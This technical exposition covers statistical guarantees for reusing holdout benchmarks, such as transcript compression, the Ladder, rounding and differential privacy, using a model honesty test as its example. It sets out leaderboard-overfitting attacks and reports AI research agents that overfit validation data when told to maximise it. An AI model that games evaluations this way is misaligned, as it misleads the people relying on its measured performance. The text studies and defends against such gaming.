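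A bound on mutual information limits only the average gain from overfitting. For example, an evaluator might publish the whole answer key with probability 1 in 200 and otherwise reveal nothing. If the key holds 2,000 bits, the mutual information is 10 bits, and the average gain is only a quarter of a point. But once in 200 times, a submitter with no skill scores 100% on a test where its true score is 50%. If the transcript could never exceed 10 bits, the theorem would guarantee that the probability of a 50-point error is below 10^−430.

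An average also lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Russo and Zou give a separate bound for the size of the error regardless of direction, but its constant, just under 36, makes it too loose to be useful here. At 10 bits on the honesty test, the bound exceeds 100 points.

Limiting mutual information also gives some protection against large errors, but much less than limiting the transcript's length. According to Smith, if an event has probability γ for a fixed analysis, k bits of mutual information can raise that probability to at most (k + 1)/log₂(1/γ). For a one-in-a-million event and 10 bits, that limit is about 55%, while a transcript of at most 10 bits keeps the probability below about 0.1%.

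### Maximal leakage

Esposito and colleagues propose a measure that adjusts for randomness in the answers and still controls rare errors. *Maximal leakage* considers any question about the holdout and asks how much the transcript can improve the submitter's chance of guessing the answer in one attempt. It takes the question for which the improvement is greatest. For a finite number of holdouts s and transcripts y, the formula is

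L = log₂ Σ_y max_s P(y | s).

To compute L, the evaluator takes the probability of each transcript under the holdout that makes it most likely, adds these probabilities over all transcripts, and takes the logarithm of the sum. If the answers involve no randomness, every transcript that can occur contributes 1 to the sum, so L is the logarithm of the number of possible transcripts. Randomness in the answers can only reduce L.

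Suppose the evaluator reverses each verdict with a probability of one quarter. Each of the two possible answers then has a maximum probability of 3/4. These maximums sum to 1.5, so a verdict leaks log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits. Leakage adds up across adaptive rounds, so 100 such verdicts leak about 58 bits, and the margin on the honesty test is 10.5 points instead of 13.5. The noise also makes the verdicts less useful to an honest submitter.

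The resulting theorem has the same form as Dwork and colleagues', with L in place of b, and includes theirs as a special case. It needs no exceptions of probability β, and the evaluator only has to know which holdouts were possible, not how likely each one was. Smith had already defined the same quantity in 2017 as "expected log-distortion" and shown that it gives the same protection.

*Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (Esposito, Gastpar and Issa, 2019) places ordinary mutual information and maximal leakage in one family of measures, indexed by a number called the order. Mutual information has order 1 and maximal leakage has order infinity. Higher orders give more weight to rare transcripts that reveal a lot.

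The next table compares what 10 bits of each quantity guarantees on the honesty test. The mutual information row uses a bound by Bassily and colleagues, quoted by Esposito and colleagues.

| What the evaluator limits to 10 bits | Margin at 95% confidence | Margin at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the transcript | 5.2 points | 5.5 points |
| Length of the transcript, by way of approximate max-information | 6.1 points | 6.7 points |
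| Maximal leakage | 5.2 points | 5.5 points |
| Mutual information | 19.6 points | 43.7 points |

The margins in the last row are large partly because an evaluator that reveals few bits on average can occasionally reveal many. For example, an evaluator that sends nothing 95% of the time and 200 bits otherwise also reveals about 10 bits on average. If it uses those 200 bits to identify the best model on a very long list of guessing models, that model's measured score will be about 18 points too high.

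For an evaluator that only rounds scores or reports verdicts, transcript length is the most practical of these measures because the evaluator can count it in advance. Mutual information depends on the submitter's strategy and the true scores, neither of which the evaluator knows.

### What the guarantee assumes

Everything the submitter learns about the holdout has to come through answers that the evaluator has counted. An error message that quotes a prompt breaks this condition, and the evaluator's response time might too if it depends on the items. If the evaluator replies only when a model does well, each failure to reply also counts as an answer.

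Bertran and colleagues enforced this condition in software when they studied AI research agents. They kept the validation data out of the agents' workspace and gave the agents a single program that returned either a score or one bit. In a separate test, they let the agents see the validation data and told them to maximise the validation result at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the result was more than 10% better on the validation data than on data the agents had never seen.

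The rule that turns a transcript into a model must also be independent of the holdout. The submitter may use its own training data, random numbers and any amount of expertise, because none of these depends on which prompts the evaluator drew. Bertran and colleagues treat these inputs as fixed, prove the bound for each value they could take, and conclude that it holds overall.

This condition is hard to check for AI agents. If the language model behind an agent saw some of the holdout's prompts during training, the agent's choices depend on those prompts before the evaluator has given any answer. The list of possible final models is then not independent of the holdout, and the first step of the proof fails. A human researcher who used the same holdout in an earlier project creates the same problem, unless the evaluator also counts the answers from that project.

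Hoeffding's inequality requires each item's score to lie within a fixed range, and the margin grows in proportion to that range. If the minimum predicted probability is 10⁻¹⁵, the log loss on one item can be as high as 34.5. After a single answer of 22 bits, the margin on 2,000 items would be about 2.4, more than three times the loss of a model that assigns equal probability to two labels (0.69). A higher minimum probability would reduce both the range and the margin.

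Xu and Raginsky's result also covers unbounded scores whose extreme values are rare enough. For scores with heavier tails, where extreme values are more common, *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) replaces mutual information with other measures of dependence.

The inequality also requires the evaluator to draw the items independently. Suppose the 2,000 prompts were ten variants of each of 200 templates, and every model gave the same result on all ten variants. The argument about transcripts would still hold, but the holdout would contain only 200 independent items, so the margin after 10 bits would be 16.3 points instead of 5.2.

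## How can hundreds of answers amount to only a few bits?

A hundred pass-or-fail verdicts count as 100 bits only if every sequence of passes and fails is possible. An evaluator can rule out most sequences by limiting how often one of the two verdicts may occur. Suppose the pass mark on the honesty test is so high that nearly every submission fails, and the evaluator closes the test after the fifth pass. If we count any unused verdicts as fails, the number of possible transcripts is

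C(100, 0) + C(100, 1) + … + C(100, 5) = 79,375,496,

where C(100, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the 100 verdicts are passes. This is about 2^26, so the 100 verdicts reveal only 26 bits. The margin at 95% confidence is 7.4 points instead of 13.5.

The saving comes from assuming that every submission fails and recording only the positions of the passes. Anyone who knows the submitter's rule can then rebuild the whole exchange by running the rule and answering "pass" at the recorded positions and "fail" everywhere else. They will arrive at the same final model.

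Computer scientists call this transcript compression. *Separating Adaptive Streaming from Oblivious Streaming* (2021) defines an evaluator's answers as compressible to b bits if, for each submitter who follows a fixed rule, a single list of at most 2^b transcripts contains the actual transcript no matter which holdout is used.

With a limit of five passes, the number of bits grows slowly with the number of verdicts:

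| Verdicts | Bits with no limit on passes | Bits with at most five passes | Margin with at most five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 26 | 7.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 43 | 9.1 points |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 60 | 10.6 points |

Ten times as many verdicts add only about 17 bits, because each pass has ten times as many possible positions. Without the limit on passes, the margin for 1,000 verdicts would be about 42 points. The saving shrinks as passes become more common. A transcript of 100 verdicts can hold 69 bits if up to 20 may be passes, and 99 bits if up to 50 may be.

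This count doesn't depend on how the evaluator drew the items, and *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* (2022) uses that fact to extend the guarantee to items that are not independent.

### SparseValidate

Dwork and colleagues turn this idea into a general procedure called SparseValidate. The submitter may ask any yes-or-no question about the whole holdout. The evaluator sets budgets of m total questions and B "yes" answers, and stops answering when either runs out.

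The simplest question is whether a model's score reaches a certain level. A submitter could also ask the evaluator to run a whole analysis on the holdout and report whether the result differs from the one on the training data. For example, the evaluator might select the most useful variables in each dataset and check how much the selections overlap. The answer can even flip when a single item changes, which methods based on differential privacy, such as the same paper's Thresholdout, can't allow.

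The guarantee concerns questions that would rarely get a "yes" on a fresh holdout. Suppose that any question the submitter might ask at step i would get one with probability at most β_i if it were fixed in advance. Then the question the submitter actually asks gets a "yes" with probability at most ℓ_i·β_i, where

ℓ_i = Σ_{j=0}^{min(i−1, B)} C(i−1, j) ≤ m^B.

The factor ℓ_i is the number of possible transcripts before question i, since at most B of the i − 1 earlier answers can be "yes". (The theorem as printed has C(i, j), but its proof counts strings of length i − 1.)

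For example, suppose a submitter uses its own practice prompts to estimate each model's honesty, then asks whether the model's score on the hidden test is more than 8 points below that estimate. If the estimate is no higher than the true score, a fixed model gets a "yes" with probability at most exp(−2 × 2,000 × 0.08²), or about 8 in a trillion. With a budget of five "yes" answers, there are about 75 million possible transcripts before the hundredth question. Multiplying these two numbers gives at most a 0.06% chance of a false alarm on that question, and the chance across all 100 questions is below 1%. A "yes" is thus strong evidence that the practice estimate was too high.

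Dwork and colleagues also give a simple rule for choosing the budget. If B is at most τ²n/ln m, the measured scores of all the models the submitter asks about will be within τ of their true scores, except with probability at most 2·exp(−τ²n). This bound is Hoeffding's inequality with half the exponent. For a 10-point margin on the honesty test, the rule allows about 485 million questions if the evaluator stops at the first "yes", but only 148 if the evaluator stops at the fourth.

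A "yes" means that an estimate is wrong but doesn't give the right value. The evaluator can supply a correction, but this adds to the transcript. If each correction can take 20 values, 100 answers with at most five corrections amount to 48 bits, compared with 26 bits without the corrected values. Dwork and colleagues suggest that using a separate dataset for corrections will often be more efficient.

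The analyst is responsible for using the budget economically. An analyst who keeps asking about poor estimates will soon use up the "yes" answers, and the evaluator will then stop responding.

### Predictions that improve with each surprise

SparseValidate always predicts "no". An evaluator can make wrong predictions rarer by basing them on its earlier answers. The Median Mechanism, by Aaron Roth and Tim Roughgarden, does this for statistical queries. Dwork and colleagues analyse a version that adds no noise.

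The evaluator begins with a list of every possible small test, each made up of (log m)/α² items. Here m is the number of questions, α is one third of the error the evaluator is willing to allow, and logarithms are to base 2. For each question, the evaluator follows three steps:

1. It works out the average that each test on the list would give, and takes the median of these averages as its prediction.
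2. If the prediction is within 2α of the average on the real holdout, it gives the prediction as its answer.
3. Otherwise it gives the real average, rounded to a multiple of α, and removes from the list every test whose average is too far from that answer.

The prediction depends only on earlier questions and answers, so a submitter with enough computing power could calculate it without the evaluator. When the evaluator answers with the prediction, the submitter learns only that there was no surprise.

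No submitter can cause surprises indefinitely. Each surprise removes at least half the list, because if the median answer is too far from the real average, so are the answers from every test on the far side of the median. But the list never becomes empty, since for any m questions some small test agrees with the real holdout to within α on all of them. The number of surprises is therefore at most log|X|·log m/α², where |X| is the number of possible items.

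To rebuild the transcript, we need the position and rounded value of each surprising answer. A position takes log m bits and a value takes log(1/α), so the total is at most

b ≤ (log|X|·log m/α²)·(log m + log(1/α)).

For a fixed error and a fixed set of possible items, the number of holdout items needed grows roughly with the square of log m, where m is the number of questions. The number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with the square root of the holdout's size.

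The constants are very large, however. Suppose 100 yes-or-no features describe each prompt, and the evaluator wants every answer to be within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence. The theorem then requires about 4.2 billion items for 1,000 questions and 29 billion for a billion questions. That is only about seven times as many items for a million times as many questions, but for up to about 20 million questions, drawing a fresh sample for each one would take fewer items in total.

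The method is also far too slow to run. With 1,000 questions in this example, each small test would contain about 9,000 items, and the list would start with about 2^900,000 tests. The evaluator would have to compute a median over the remaining list for every question. We shouldn't expect a faster algorithm to do the same job in general, because Steinke and Ullman's theorem limits efficient evaluators to about n² questions.

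### The one-bit ladder

A leaderboard's answers can be encoded in far fewer bits by predicting that each new submission hasn't beaten the best so far. Bertran and colleagues use this prediction in their one-bit ladder, which answers only "improved" or "not improved". (Blum and Hardt's Ladder also publishes a rounded score.) The evaluator stops after T submissions or K improvements, whichever comes first.

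The proof again counts possible histories:

1. The first submission has nothing to beat, so it always counts as an improvement.
2. The positions of the other j − 1 improvements among the remaining T − 1 submissions determine which model makes the j-th improvement. There are at most C(T−1, j−1) such histories. If a history is shorter than T, filling it up with "not improved" leaves the best model unchanged.
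3. The evaluator divides its total risk δ into shares δ_1, …, δ_K, one for each improvement, and applies Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound to the histories for each, as before.

The margin for the model at the j-th improvement is therefore

ε_j = √(ln(2·C(T−1, j−1)/δ_j) / (2n)).

Bertran and colleagues set T = 50 and K = 7, and divide a 5% risk equally among the seven improvements. The table shows the margins for a test of 5,000 items, one of the sizes they used, and for the honesty test.

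| Improvement | Possible histories | Margin with 5,000 items | Margin with 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 points | 3.8 points |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 3.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 points | 6.2 points |
| 5th | 211,876 | 4.2 points | 6.7 points |
| 6th | 1,906,884 | 4.5 points | 7.1 points |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 points | 7.4 points |

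Fifty unrestricted verdicts would have given a margin of 9.8 points on the honesty test. Counting each improvement separately narrows the margin mainly for the early ones. A single bound covering all seven improvements would give a margin of 4.7 points for each on the 5,000-item test.

If the seventh improvement scores 90% on the honesty test, Hoeffding's inequality puts its true score between 82.6% and 97.4%. Here too, the sharper inequality for right-or-wrong scoring gives a narrower interval, from 85.0% to 93.9%. This interval extends further below 90% than above it because scores closer to 50% vary more from one sample to another.

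These margins hold for all seven models together, so if two intervals don't overlap, the later model really is better. But the evaluator has to keep the measured scores private until the run ends, or they would count as part of the transcript.

### Why the budget comes first

The count is valid only if the evaluator fixes T and K before the run. Suppose it sets no limit, counts two improvements in 50 submissions, and then reports the margin for a budget of two. With a different holdout, it might have counted 20 improvements and used the margin for 20. Each budget's margin has a 5% risk of error, and the evaluator's choice of margin depends on the holdout. The total risk could therefore be as high as the sum of the risks for all the budgets it might have chosen.

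For the same reason, an evaluator that planned to stop after five passes can't allow a sixth and keep the margin calculated for five. It has to recalculate the margin for a procedure that allows more passes, and that procedure must also have been fixed in advance.

The evaluator can avoid a hard limit by planning for every possible number of surprises. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (Rogers, Srebro and colleagues, 2019) does this with a method called Guess and Check. The evaluator splits its data in two, uses one part to guess each answer and its margin by any method, and checks the guess against the other part. If the guess passes, the evaluator publishes it unchanged. If it fails, the evaluator publishes the average from the checking part, rounded as coarsely as the promised margin allows.

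Only failed guesses use up the second part of the data. If f of the first i − 1 guesses failed, the evaluator counts C(i−1, f) possible sets of positions for the failures, multiplied by the number of values each rounded correction could have taken. It also gives each combination of i and f a share of the total risk, and the shares shrink quickly enough that they never add up to more than the total, even over an endless run. Later checks become stricter after each failure, and the evaluator stops when the data can no longer support the promised margin.

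In simulations, Rogers and colleagues found that this could improve on the worst-case bounds for noisy answers by orders of magnitude. The gain depends on how good the guesses are.

Dividing the risk in a similar way would let the one-bit ladder run without preset limits, but make it somewhat less precise. On the honesty test, if the seventh improvement came on the fiftieth submission, its margin would be about 8.8 points instead of 7.4.

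### When a submitter can make every answer surprising

A submitter can use up the one-bit ladder's budget without learning anything useful. The submitter can start with a model that is dishonest on almost every topic and make it honest on a few more topics each time. Every submission then improves on the last, so the evaluator stops after seven. The statistical guarantee still holds, but the test is used up. If several teams share the ladder, one careless or hostile team can use up the budget for all of them.

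Removing the limit on improvements would keep the test open, but each answer could again carry a full bit. Suppose a submitter starts with a model that guesses at random. The submitter divides all possible prompts into 20 equally common groups by their wording, reverses the model's answers on one group at a time, and keeps each reversal that the evaluator calls an improvement. A reversal succeeds almost half the time, so the evaluator's answers are nearly unpredictable. After all 20 groups, the model scores about 54% on the test on average, although its true score is still 50%. With a limit of seven improvements, the run usually ends after about 14 submissions, and the test score rises by about 2.6 points on average.

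Surprises can also become common when a leaderboard measures several criteria, because a model that is not the best overall may still be the best under some weighting of them. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that let users choose the weights. For every weighting a user requests, the evaluator has to estimate the best true score so far.

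Suppose three models are submitted in turn and tested on two tasks. The first has error rates of 10% and 90%, the second has 40% on both, and the third has 90% and 10%. If users weight the tasks equally, the second model beats the first by 10 points. If they care only about the second task, the third model beats the others by at least 30 points. Each submission therefore sets a new record under some weighting.

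Allouah and Duchi define *frontier capacity* as the length of the longest sequence of score profiles in which each new profile beats all earlier ones by a fixed margin under some weighting. With enough criteria, this length can exceed the number of submissions. A submitter can then make every submission set a record, so the evaluator has to reveal new information each time.

If the number of criteria, the error and the confidence level are fixed, the number of test items the evaluator needs grows only with log k, where k is the number of submissions. But once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, the number of items has to grow with √k, the same rate as for an evaluator that answers every adaptive question accurately.

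Allouah and Duchi tested this with an attack on saved results from four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. The attacker submitted random routers, which decide for each prompt which of two models should answer it, and then used the evaluator's feedback to combine the routers by majority vote. In one condition, the evaluator revealed a router's overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, the evaluator revealed a router's score on each task whenever no earlier submission was at least as good on every task.

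| Average over the four benchmarks | Overall records only | Scores on each task |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap between reused and held-out scores, 90th percentile | 4.1 points | 8.4 points |
| Trials in which the attacker came first on the reused items but not on the held-out ones | 49% | 95% |

The attacker made 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, far more than most developers would. Reporting only new overall records cut the share of false wins from 99% to under 1% on HELM Lite, a collection of language-model tasks, but only from 88% to 76% on LiveBench. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development leads to this kind of overfitting.

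## What does rounding a score protect, and what does it hide?

The methods in the previous section reveal fewer bits by making most answers predictable. An evaluator can also reveal fewer bits by rounding scores. On the honesty test, an exact score carries up to 11 bits, a score rounded to the nearest percentage point up to 6.7, and a score rounded to the nearest 5 points up to 4.4.

### The rounding step and the sampling error

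How much rounding harms an honest submitter depends on how large the rounding step is compared with the sampling error. For a model with a true score near 90%, the sampling error is about 0.67 points. Rounding adds another error, whose typical size is the step divided by √12. Rounding to whole points adds an error of 0.29 points, which brings the combined error to √(0.67² + 0.29²), or 0.73 points.

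| Score reported to the nearest | Possible values | Bits per score | Typical error near 90% | Margin after 10 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points (exact) | 2,001 | 11.0 | 0.67 points | 14.1 points |
| 0.5 points | 201 | 7.7 | 0.69 points | 11.9 points |
| 1 point | 101 | 6.7 | 0.73 points | 11.2 points |
| 5 points | 21 | 4.4 | 1.6 points | 9.2 points |

Rounding to half a point adds almost no error to an honest submitter's score. Rounding to whole points raises the typical error by 9%, about as much as removing 300 of the 2,000 items. When scores are rounded to the nearest 5 points, most of the error comes from the rounding.

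Most of the information that rounding removes is leakage about the holdout's prompts. If the submitter already knows that a model's true score is 90%, an exact score reveals about 5.8 bits about those prompts on average, and a score rounded to whole points reveals about 1.6. A score rounded to the nearest 5 points reveals less than 0.01 bits, because it almost always comes out as 90%. But if the true score were 92.5%, halfway between 90% and 95%, rounding to the nearest 5 points would still reveal a full bit.

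### Why rounding alone doesn't stop overfitting

Even with rounding, each new score can add to the total number of bits the submitter receives. Twenty scores rounded to whole points can carry more bits than ten exact scores.

A submitter can also work around the rounding. With 200 exact scores, the weighted voting attack gains 12.4 points on average. When scores are rounded to whole points, it still gains 12.0, because the scores of guessing models typically vary by 1.1 points and rounding preserves most of that variation. According to Blum and Hardt, Kaggle's rounding to five decimal places leaves their attack effective on any holdout of up to 10 billion items.

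Rounding to 5 points appears to work better. Only about 5 of the 200 guessing models score far enough from 50% to change the reported value, so the gain falls to about 5 points. But a submitter who knows the right answers to some prompts can restore the attack. If every model answers the same 5% of prompts correctly and guesses on the rest, the average score rises to 52.5%. The evaluator then reports 55% for models above that average and 50% for models below it, and the vote gains nearly 10 points again.

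The example with 1,000 topics has the same weakness. Making an honest model dishonest on one topic makes it fail about two items, so its score, rounded to a whole point, is still 100%. But the submitter can first make the model dishonest on a few topics, until failing one more item would lower the reported score to 99%. The submitter can then test each additional topic and learn from the score whether the holdout contains any prompts on it. Finding this starting point takes some extra submissions, but after that the submitter can discover the missed topics as before.

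### What a wide step hides

Suppose a submitter improves a model's true score from 90% to 92%. If the new model answers correctly on 3% of prompts that the old one got wrong, and fails on 1% that the old one got right, then with 2,000 test prompts the difference between the two measured scores has a sampling error of about 0.4 points. That is small enough to detect the improvement easily. Even if the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the error would be only 0.9 points, and scores rounded to whole points would show a rise more than nine times in ten.

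With 5-point steps, both models usually get 90%. The new model gets 95% only if its measured score reaches 92.5%, which happens about one time in five. The submitter then sees a rise of 5 points instead of 2. Whether an improvement shows up depends heavily on where the model starts. A rise from 91.5% to 93.5% would usually show up because it crosses the 92.5% boundary.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to give informative scores without letting the bits grow with every answer. The evaluator chooses a step η in advance and publishes the first model's score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. For each later submission, it follows three steps:

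1. It calculates the measured score privately.
2. If that score beats the last published score by more than η, it publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise it repeats the last published score.

Blum and Hardt judge the result by its *leaderboard error*, the largest gap at any time between the published score and the best true score among the models submitted by then.

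To bound this error, they count the possible transcripts. Each new published score is at least η higher than the last, so there can be only about 1/η of them. Recording one takes log₂ k bits for its position among k submissions and log₂(1/η) bits for its value. The whole transcript therefore takes about (1/η)·log₂(k/η) bits, however many submissions fail to lead. Putting this into the formula for the margin gives

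ε ≈ √(ln(k/η) / (2ηn)).

The published score can also differ from the best measured score by up to η, so the total error is at most ε + η. A smaller step allows more new scores and so increases ε, while a larger step makes the published score coarser. *the ladder mechanism for ml competitions*, an online note on the paper, balances the two by setting ε equal to η. This gives 2η³n ≈ ln(k/η), so both the step and the error are of order

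(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The number of submissions, k, appears only inside the logarithm because it affects only the log₂ k bits for each position. The cube root comes from the step, η. Halving η doubles the number of possible new scores, so it requires about twice as many bits, and halving ε quadruples the items needed for each bit. Halving the total error therefore takes about eight times as many items, compared with four times for a list of models fixed in advance.

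For 200 submissions to the honesty test, this balance gives a step of about 12 points and an error bound of 25 points. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) describes a more compact way to count. The published score never falls, so the transcript can be reconstructed from the positions at which the score reached each multiple of η. The table uses a direct count of these histories for 200 submissions, at 95% confidence.

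| Step | Bits | Margin ε | Guaranteed error, ε + η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 272 | 21.9 points | 22.9 points |
| 2 points | 178 | 17.8 points | 19.8 points |
| 5 points | 97 | 13.3 points | 18.3 points |
| 10 points | 59 | 10.6 points | 20.6 points |
| 20 points | 36 | 8.5 points | 28.5 points |

A step of about 5 points gives the best guarantee, but it still allows an error of 18 points, which is too large to separate most competing models. The error bound grows more slowly with the number of submissions than it would under plain rounding. At the same step, it rises to 22.2 points after 2,000 submissions and 25.4 after 20,000. If the evaluator reported every score to the nearest 5 points, the bound would be 39 points after 200 submissions and more than 100 after 2,000.

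Zheng simplifies the Ladder by removing the separate test against η. The evaluator publishes the best measured score so far, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, so the published score is within half a step of the best measured score. With a step of 5 points, this reduces the guaranteed error bound from 18.3 to 15.8 points. Ignoring constants and logarithms, Zheng estimates that a precision of 10 points needs roughly 1,000 items and a precision of 1 point roughly a million. For 200 submissions, the direct count requires about 9,000 items for 10 points and 3.8 million for 1 point.

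### Several teams and several accounts

The count above covers one Ladder. Competitions usually show each team's best score, and Blum and Hardt suggest running a separate Ladder for each team. If teams can see each other's scores, all of these Ladders count towards the total. With 5-point steps, five teams making 40 submissions each would have a margin of about 21 points on the honesty test, compared with 13.3 points for 200 submissions to a single Ladder.

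One person with several accounts can exploit this. Zheng proves that the error is at most of order (M·log k/n)^(1/3), where M is the number of accounts. If the submitter opens a new account for every model, every score is a first score that the evaluator has to publish, so the Ladder works like an ordinary leaderboard. In Zheng's simulation of an ordinary leaderboard with 1,000 items, the voting attack used random guesses to reach a score of about 80% within 1,000 submissions. Blum and Hardt propose running one Ladder for each rank instead of each team, which doesn't rely on participants using only one account.

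Publishing only exact ranks also reveals test answers. Zheng describes a submitter with two accounts who submits the same answers from both, except for one. Whichever account ranks higher has that answer right. The submitter continues from the better version, changing one answer at a time, and eventually gets every answer right without seeing a score. To prevent this, the evaluator has to let models with slightly different scores share a rank.

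### What the Ladder withholds

If a model doesn't beat the published score by enough, the submitter learns only that. If the published score is 90% and the step is 5 points, a model that scores 94% gets the same response as one that scores 60%. The submitter can't tell a promising idea from a harmful one, or find out how much the score falls when a component is removed.

Small improvements do add up, because the evaluator compares each model with the last published score rather than the last submission. If three successive models scored 92%, 94% and 96%, the evaluator would publish a new score after the third. But the submitter wouldn't know which of the three changes had helped.

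A minimum step is a particular problem at the top of the honesty test's scale. After publishing 95%, an evaluator with a 5-point step can never publish a higher score, because a model would have to score more than 100%. The published score would stay at 95% whether the best model was dishonest on one prompt in 20 or never. Bertran and colleagues' one-bit ladder has no minimum step, so it can still report that improvement, although it publishes no score.

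### A step that adjusts itself

A single step rarely suits a whole competition, so Blum and Hardt also propose a version that needs no preset step. The evaluator compares each new model with the current leader item by item. It calculates the standard deviation s of the differences between their marks, and publishes the new score if it beats the last published one by more than

s/√n.

This is the sampling error of the difference between the two scores. Two unrelated models that are each honest 90% of the time disagree on about 18% of prompts, so the new one has to lead by about 0.9 points. If the new model fixes the old one's failures on 3% of prompts and fails on another 1% that the old one got right, a lead of about 0.4 points is enough. The threshold also shrinks as models approach 100%, because two very accurate models can disagree on only a few prompts, and this removes the problem at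 the top of the scale.

The rule has no proven guarantee like the fixed-step Ladder's. It amounts to a significance test at roughly the 15% level, which Blum and Hardt describe as mainly heuristic. Submitters choose their models adaptively, so the test's usual assumptions don't hold, and the evaluator doesn't correct for applying it many times. The evaluator also rounds winning scores only to the nearest 1/n, so it publishes exact accuracies.

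Blum and Hardt also ran a stronger form of their voting attack against this version, in which the submitter combined only the guesses that had set a new record. The combined submission still scored within the range expected for the best of that many random guesses. Each record makes another less likely, so k guesses produce only about log k records, and the submitter has few votes to combine.

They then examined its effect on ordinary participants, using the files from Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction competition. In that competition, 200 teams made 1,830 submissions, of which 1,785 could be processed. Kaggle had used 3,600 test samples for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the final ranking. Blum and Hardt recalculated both rankings with the parameter-free Ladder and compared the top ten places:

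| Ranking | Changes in the top ten |
|---|---|
| Public | 5th fell to 7th; 6th and 7th each moved up one place |
| Final | 6th and 8th swapped places |

To check whether such changes mattered, they compared the leading public submission with each of the next nine on the final data. After correcting for the number of comparisons, only the submissions in 8th and 9th place differed significantly from the leader. Most of the top ten were therefore too close for their exact order to mean much.

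This is good evidence that the Ladder would have preserved the useful part of the ranking. We can learn little from it about whether the Ladder prevents overfitting, because the competition showed almost none without it. It also can't show how the teams would have performed with less feedback, because they chose all 1,785 submissions after seeing Kaggle's ordinary scores, including scores that the Ladder would have withheld.

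Zheng found a way to defeat the parameter-free version. The submitter answers "yes" to half the items and "no" to the other half, then repeatedly swaps one "yes" with one "no". If both answers were wrong, the swap makes both right and raises the score by 2/n. The old and new submissions differ on only two items, so the threshold is about √2/n, or 1.4/n. The increase exceeds this threshold, so the evaluator publishes the new score. The submitter keeps that swap and tries another.

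On a test the size of the honesty test, a submitter who could change individual answers would gain about 4.5 points from 200 swaps and 17 from 1,000. A minimum step would prevent this because no single swap improves the score by more than 0.1 points.

### Better rates

Blum and Hardt proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error smaller than order √(log k/n), even when the submitter fixes all the models in advance. That left a gap between this limit and the Ladder's cube root. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, partly closed it with the Shaky Ladder, which adds random noise both to the comparison with the previous best and to the published score. Its error is at most of order

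log(k)^(2/5) · log(kn)^(1/5) / n^(2/5).

Ignoring logarithms, halving the error now takes about 5.7 times as many items instead of eight.

Hardt also showed why the noise matters. A leaderboard is *faithful* if each new score it publishes is usually within 1/(2√n) of the measured score, which is 1.1 points on the honesty test. The error of a faithful leaderboard can't shrink faster than n^(−1/3), apart from logarithmic factors. Hardt classes both versions of the Ladder as faithful. The parameter-free version clearly is, but a Ladder with 5-point steps can publish a score 2.5 points off, so it doesn't meet the definition as written.

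The proof uses an attack that keeps the Ladder publishing new scores. Random guesses alone soon stop setting records. But a submitter who knows the answers to some easy items can start by deliberately getting many of them wrong, then correct a few after each new record. This gives the next set of guesses a good chance of beating the published score, so the submitter can run the voting attack as before.

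In simulations of the voting step, Hardt found that noise about three times the sampling error removed most of the gain. Noise of that size would be about 3.4 points on the honesty test. The simulations used the ordinary voting attack with varying numbers of queries, so they measured how noise affects the vote, not how the complete Shaky Ladder performs.

The theorem itself is of little use at this scale. For 200 submissions to the honesty test and a 5% risk of failure, the settings in the proof give a step of about 90 points. Hardt says these settings are chosen to prove the theorem and may not suit practical use.

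A better rate may be hard to find. Hardt proved that a leaderboard accurate to within α/2 for 1/α² submissions could answer 1/(3α) arbitrary adaptive queries to within α. For example, a leaderboard accurate to 2.5 points over 400 submissions could answer six such queries to within 5 points. The evaluator would turn each query into a series of artificial submissions with steadily improving scores, and work out the answer by seeing which one set a new record. Any leaderboard with a better rate than the Shaky Ladder would therefore improve on the best method then known for answering general adaptive queries. Hardt still conjectured that an error of order 1/√n might be achievable.

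## When does adding noise protect better than coarsening?

An evaluator can give detailed answers instead of coarse ones and add enough random noise to hide the effect of any one test item. The theory comes from differential privacy, a definition computer scientists developed to protect people whose records are in a database. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork and colleagues were the first to prove that it also protects a reused dataset.

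A randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in a single item and any set O of possible outputs,

P(A(S) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(A(S′) ∈ O) + δ.

Differential privacy with δ = 0 is called pure differential privacy. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.03, replacing one prompt in the honesty test can change the probability of any outcome by at most about 3%.

### Why private answers prevent overfitting

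Anything a submitter computes from differentially private answers is also differentially private, as long as those answers are the submitter's only access to the holdout. The evaluator can therefore treat its answers and the submitter's choices as one procedure that turns a holdout into a final model, without knowing the submitter's strategy.

If we pick one of the 2,000 prompts at random, the chance that the final model is honest on it is the average measured score. If the evaluator had replaced that prompt with another before the run began, the final model would have had no contact with the original prompt, so its chance of being honest on it would be the average true score. Under pure differential privacy, these two chances differ by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 0.03 and an average true score of 90%, the average measured score can be at most 92.7%.

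This argument covers only the average, but Dwork and colleagues also bound the probability of large errors. If the whole exchange is τ-differentially private, the measured score exceeds the true score by τ or more with probability at most 3·exp(−τ²n). On the honesty test, this gives a margin of 4.5 points at 95% confidence.

### Short answers and private answers

A short answer is not necessarily private. If a submitter asks whether a model was honest on the first prompt in the holdout, the one-bit answer barely widens the margin but completely reveals the result on that prompt. Even an ordinary verdict on the whole test violates the definition of privacy. If the pass mark is 1,800 honest answers and a model gives exactly 1,800, changing one prompt can turn a certain pass into a certain fail.

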